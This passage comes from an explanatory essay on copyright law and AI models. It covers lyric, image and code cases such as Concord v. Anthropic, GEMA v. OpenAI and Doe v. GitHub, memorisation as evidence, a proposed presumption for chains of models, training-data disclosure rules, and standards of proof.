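Lee heard the arguments on 21 October 2026 but didn't rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to the fair use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify. But nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. No decision had appeared by the end of November.

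Her complaint shows why an expert preparing such evidence should sort the outputs by type before counting them. A chorus repeated word for word, a mixture of several songs and a new song in a familiar style raise different legal issues, and a single total could hide the few outputs that are copies.

The publishers have a second lawsuit against Anthropic, over more than 20,000 songs. A judge dismissed the claims in that lawsuit on 4 November but let the publishers amend their complaint, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports.

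### Copies inside a model

Two European courts gave apparently opposite answers to the second question in November 2025. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because it had never stored them. Getty had dropped its main claim, about training, because it couldn't show that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and argued instead that Stability had imported an infringing article. The judge accepted that such an article could be intangible.

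A week later, a regional court in Munich decided *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about nine German songs. ChatGPT had output the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models hold only patterns learned from the training data as a whole. The court compared the outputs with the originals and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that the memorised lyrics in the models were reproductions, and that the German exception for text and data mining didn't cover them.

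The judges disagreed partly because they had different evidence. GEMA could point to recognisable lyrics, while Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. The evidence can also differ between works in the same model. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* but hardly any of *Sandman Slim*, so George Orwell's publisher would have a much better argument than Richard Kadrey that the model contains a copy.

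Both were first-instance decisions, and Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025. Neither binds a US court. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed that Claude had kept compressed copies of the authors' books and still found that the training was fair use. An extraction result that proves infringement in Munich may therefore prove only the first step of a US case, because the defendant can still argue fair use.

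### Copies in the output

When an output repeats a long passage, similarity is usually easy to prove, but it is often harder to establish who made the copy. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics its chatbot produced because users had made only simple requests. Under Anthropic's argument in *Concord*, users would be responsible.

The session log and the number of attempts are relevant to who is responsible for the output. The developer can hardly blame the user if an ordinary request produces a whole song, but has a better argument if an investigator had to paste in half the song and try hundreds of times. Tests by a copyright owner's investigators show only what the model can output, so the owner may still need customer logs to prove that anyone else received the text.

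### Doe v. GitHub and the removal of credits

The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* had published code on GitHub under licences that required credit, and they complained that Copilot could reproduce the code without it. They relied mainly on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US statute, and did not sue for copyright infringement. Section 1202(b) prohibits the intentional removal of copyright management information, the American term for rights management information, such as credits and licence terms.

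The district court dismissed the DMCA claim, and the programmers appealed. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 16 September 2026 in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, in an opinion by Judge Eric Miller (2026). The panel accepted that the programmers had standing, the right to bring their claim in federal court, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury.

The programmers' complaint included examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim". But it also described Copilot as a program that learns statistical patterns and produces the most likely continuation of a prompt. The panel concluded that such a tool creates "new works that never contained that information". Since nobody had removed a notice from an existing copy, the programmers had no claim about the outputs under section 1202(b).

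The programmers also argued that the companies had removed the notices during training. The panel refused to consider this argument because the programmers had forfeited it. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, they had not told the court clearly enough that they wanted to pursue it.

### The case for the ruling

The wording of section 1202(b) favours the companies. "Remove" and "alter" describe acts done to an existing notice, which differ from leaving a name out of new code. Similarly, someone who photocopies page 50 of a novel may infringe copyright but has not removed the title page.

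Supporters also argue that the programmers' reading would have turned a law against piracy into a general duty to give credit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomes the decision as a defence of programmers and internet users (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that under the programmers' reading, every output resembling existing code could lead to a lawsuit. Some writers also opposed that reading, and Authors Alliance (2025) told the court that new adaptations don't have to carry the original's credits and that section 1202(b) doesn't reach clearly lawful uses.

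Bersh explains that this reach would matter because courts have mostly refused to allow fair use as a defence to section 1202 claims, so a developer could win on infringement and still lose over missing credits. She regards *Kadrey* as a narrow exception. The plaintiffs had alleged that Meta removed their notices to conceal infringement, and that claim failed once Chhabria found that the training was fair use and so not infringement.

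The damages can also be large because the statute sets a minimum of $2,500 per violation. The programmers counted three violations for every unlawful output, one each for the missing credit, copyright notice and licence terms. If each of Copilot's 1.2 million users at the time had received one such output, the total would have been $9 billion. The complaint also gave a more cautious estimate of $90 million, which assumed that only 1% of users had received one.

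Bersh overstates the potential damages in her example. She imagines a million users who each generate ten outputs a year, with one output in 10,000 repeating protected material, and arrives at $25 billion. Those figures give 1,000 violations a year, which would mean $2.5 million in damages at the statutory minimum of $2,500 per violation and $25 million at the maximum of $25,000.

### The case against it

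The best argument against the ruling concerns exact copies. Congress passed the DMCA partly because a copy without its notice can spread online to readers who have no way of knowing its terms. A programmer who receives someone else's function from Copilot without the licence is in the same position, and it makes little difference to her whether a person deleted the notice or a model reproduced the function without it.

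In the *Reply of Doe* (2025), the programmers argued that they had alleged removal from an existing work and were not asking for a general right to attribution. They treated an identical match as one kind of evidence of removal, not as a legal requirement. The Authors Guild and three publishers' associations filed a brief supporting them.

In an article published before the ruling, Bersh wanted to limit section 1202 but keep liability for outputs that exactly match the training data. She argues that developers can detect such matches, whereas crediting everything that influenced an output may be impossible. She compares this to the exemption Congress gave broadcasters who, for technical or financial reasons, can't avoid omitting credits. Under her rule, the allegation that Copilot produced identical copies might have survived.

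The research on memorisation also makes it harder to call every output a new work. If a model has stored a long function and prints it unchanged, the code isn't new, even if the file is. But memorisation alone doesn't prove that a copyright notice was removed. The model may have stored the function without its notice, or a prompt may have started the output halfway down the file, below the notice.

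The panel's reading seems right for code that merely resembles the original. It is harder to accept for a long exact copy, although the code's owner can still sue for infringement.

### What the ruling leaves open

The court didn't decide whether AI training is fair use, or rule on the programmers' two claims for breach of contract, although CCIA credits it in a headline with saving AI training. CCIA itself acknowledges that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

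The court also made no findings about how Copilot works. It was reviewing a dismissal, so it relied on the complaint's description. A later plaintiff could allege that a model stores a particular file and present extraction results as support. Nobody yet knows whether that would persuade the court.

A claim about training needs different evidence. The most useful would be data-preparation code that deleted copyright notices, along with messages that explain why. In New York, a judge has let claims by the *Daily News* and the Center for Investigative Reporting proceed that OpenAI removed copyright information during training. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a judge in California dismissed a 3D artist's similar claim against Meta but let the artist try again.

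An output that includes credits can complicate such a case. Earlier in *Concord*, Lee noted that some of Claude's answers named the songwriters, which arguably weakened the claim that Anthropic had designed Claude to remove credits. Bersh disagrees, because a model may separate a credit from the work in training and later generate the credit again as a guess. The publishers' removal claim is still in dispute. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports...* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the GitHub decision to Lee the day after it came out.

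The opinion addresses code that a model emits, not a user's request to rewrite existing code. If a user uploads a file with a licence notice and asks an assistant to return the same code without it, that looks much more like removal from an existing copy, and the session log would record who asked for it. If the assistant instead writes substantially new code, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning favours the user, though the user may still face an infringement claim.

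### A presumption for chains of models

None of these rulings deals with a model trained on another model's outputs. To prove access, a plaintiff normally has to show only that the defendant had an opportunity to copy, but Mukherjee and Chang argue that AI developers can dismiss a similarity as coincidence and demand proof that they trained on the work. A developer two generations down the chain can truthfully say it never had a copy of the work. Filtering may also have removed any passage the author could recognise.

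Mukherjee and Chang propose borrowing the "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule from American criminal procedure, under which courts exclude evidence that the police found through an illegal search. In the copyright version, the tree would be a model whose training a court had found infringing, and the fruit would be later models built mainly from it.

Suppose a novelist wins such a judgment against company A, and company B has trained a model largely on outputs from A's model. The novelist would first have to show that B's model was "principally derived" from A's, perhaps because B copied A's weights or used A's outputs for a substantial share of its training data. A court would then presume that B's model was tainted.

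Under an ordinary presumption, B would only have to produce some evidence of a clean history, and the novelist would still have to prove her case. Because B holds the records, Mukherjee and Chang want to make it persuade the court that its history is clean. They cite a similar rule in US patent law, which can require a manufacturer to prove that it didn't use a patented process.

B could rebut the presumption by showing independent training through dataset lists, licences and a record of each saved version of the model. Or it could show that it had removed the taint, either by retraining from scratch or by using a proven method of making the model forget. A neutral expert could test the model if the records left doubts. Mukherjee and Chang would let membership tests support this evidence but not decide the matter.

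If B failed, the court could order the affected part of the model disabled or order royalties. It could also ban the model for as long as lawful development would have taken or, as a last resort, order it destroyed.

Mukherjee and Chang expect critics to say that this would discourage innovation and favour large companies that can afford the record-keeping. They reply that developers could replace only the tainted parts, and that standard certificates would reduce the costs. They also point out that the music industry moved to licensed streaming after the courts stopped Napster, though that example shows only that one industry adapted.

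Another objection is that B might use its model for a purpose that would be fair use if B had copied the novel itself, but under the proposal that purpose wouldn't excuse A's infringement. Mukherjee and Chang accept this result in order to close the loophole. They also cite the law professor Mark Lemley, who has warned that a strict rule of this kind could penalize valuable products that don't infringe.

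They call the proposal an evidentiary rule, but under it B could be liable even if nothing in its model or outputs resembled the novel. Copyright protects a work's expression, so the proposal would significantly change what counts as infringement, not only how copying is proved. A legislature would be better placed than a court to make that change.

The trigger may also be rare, because the courts in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both found training fair on the facts before them, and a developer can settle before a court rules against it. Mukherjee and Chang would treat a model as poisonous if its developer used pirated books, but Judge Alsup in *Bartz* considered the pirated library separately from the training. A judgment against A wouldn't automatically bind B, because B had no chance to defend A's training.

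Finally, the novelist still has to connect the two models. If A watermarks its text, a trace of the watermark in B's model could help. Without that trace, she may need B's records before the presumption can apply, so the proposal depends heavily on what a court will order B to disclose.

### Rights to credit and duties to disclose

The international Berne Convention gives authors a right to claim authorship of their works, but US federal law expressly gives that right only to the makers of certain works of visual art. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court refused to extend trademark law to uncredited copying. The programmers' critics could therefore argue that the programmers were asking for a right Congress had never granted.

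In 2019, the US Copyright Office said that Congress might consider a new claim against people who knowingly remove or alter copyright information to conceal the author's identity. Such a claim would help against someone who deliberately disguises an article, but probably not against someone who doesn't know that a model has repeated one.

A broader duty to credit sources would have to define what counts as a source. A developer can find and credit long exact matches, as GitHub does for some Copilot suggestions. Crediting influence is harder because the methods for estimating it often disagree. Bersh adds that a list of the hundreds of thousands of works behind an answer would not help a user. A workable right to credit would probably have to cover only recognisable copies, which would leave out most paraphrases.

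Disclosure laws require information about the training data. The EU AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of what they trained on. The European Commission's template asks large providers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. A newspaper may find its domain on that list, but a novelist can't use it to find out whether a pirated copy of her book was in the data. Mukherjee and Chang similarly object that a summary still leaves the owner to trace the work through the chain.

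The TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2024, would let copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer used their work request a subpoena for the developer's training records. If the developer didn't comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work. This presumption is narrower than the rule for chains of models. It would help an owner establish the first of the four facts, but the court would still have to decide fair use.

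### Standards of proof outside the courts

In an ordinary US copyright case, the owner must show that copying is more likely than not. The 95% probability in the Harwick library example would be enough if a court accepted the assumptions, but the 29% would not. A flag from an AI-text detector may not be enough either, since most of the writers RADAR flagged in the earlier example were innocent.

Universities often use the same standard of proof as civil courts. US federal rules on research misconduct require the institution to prove plagiarism by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely than not. They also require proof that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Universities have an easier task than copyright plaintiffs, mainly because they don't have to show that the copied material was protected by copyright.

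Journals can act on less evidence. An editor can't force an author to hand over chat logs, but can ask for drafts and refuse to publish if the response is unsatisfactory. For a published paper, the editor can attach an expression of concern while the author's university investigates, and retract the paper if the evidence becomes clear. A retraction corrects the published record and doesn't always mean the author acted dishonestly.

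Platforms often remove material before anyone has weighed the evidence. Under section 512 of the US Copyright Act, a copyright owner can send a notice stating a good-faith belief that a post infringes. After a valid notice, the platform has to remove the post promptly to keep its protection from liability. If the person who posted it objects, the platform must generally restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. A takedown is therefore evidence that someone complained, but it doesn't establish that the post was copied.

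| Decision-maker | What usually has to be shown | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| US civil court | Infringement is more likely than not | Damages or an injunction |
| US institution under federal misconduct rules | Plagiarism is more likely than not, and at least reckless | Correction of the record or discipline |
| Journal | Serious doubt for a warning; clear evidence for a retraction | Expression of concern or retraction |
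| Platform that receives a notice | The owner's good-faith claim in the required form | Removal, with a chance to object |
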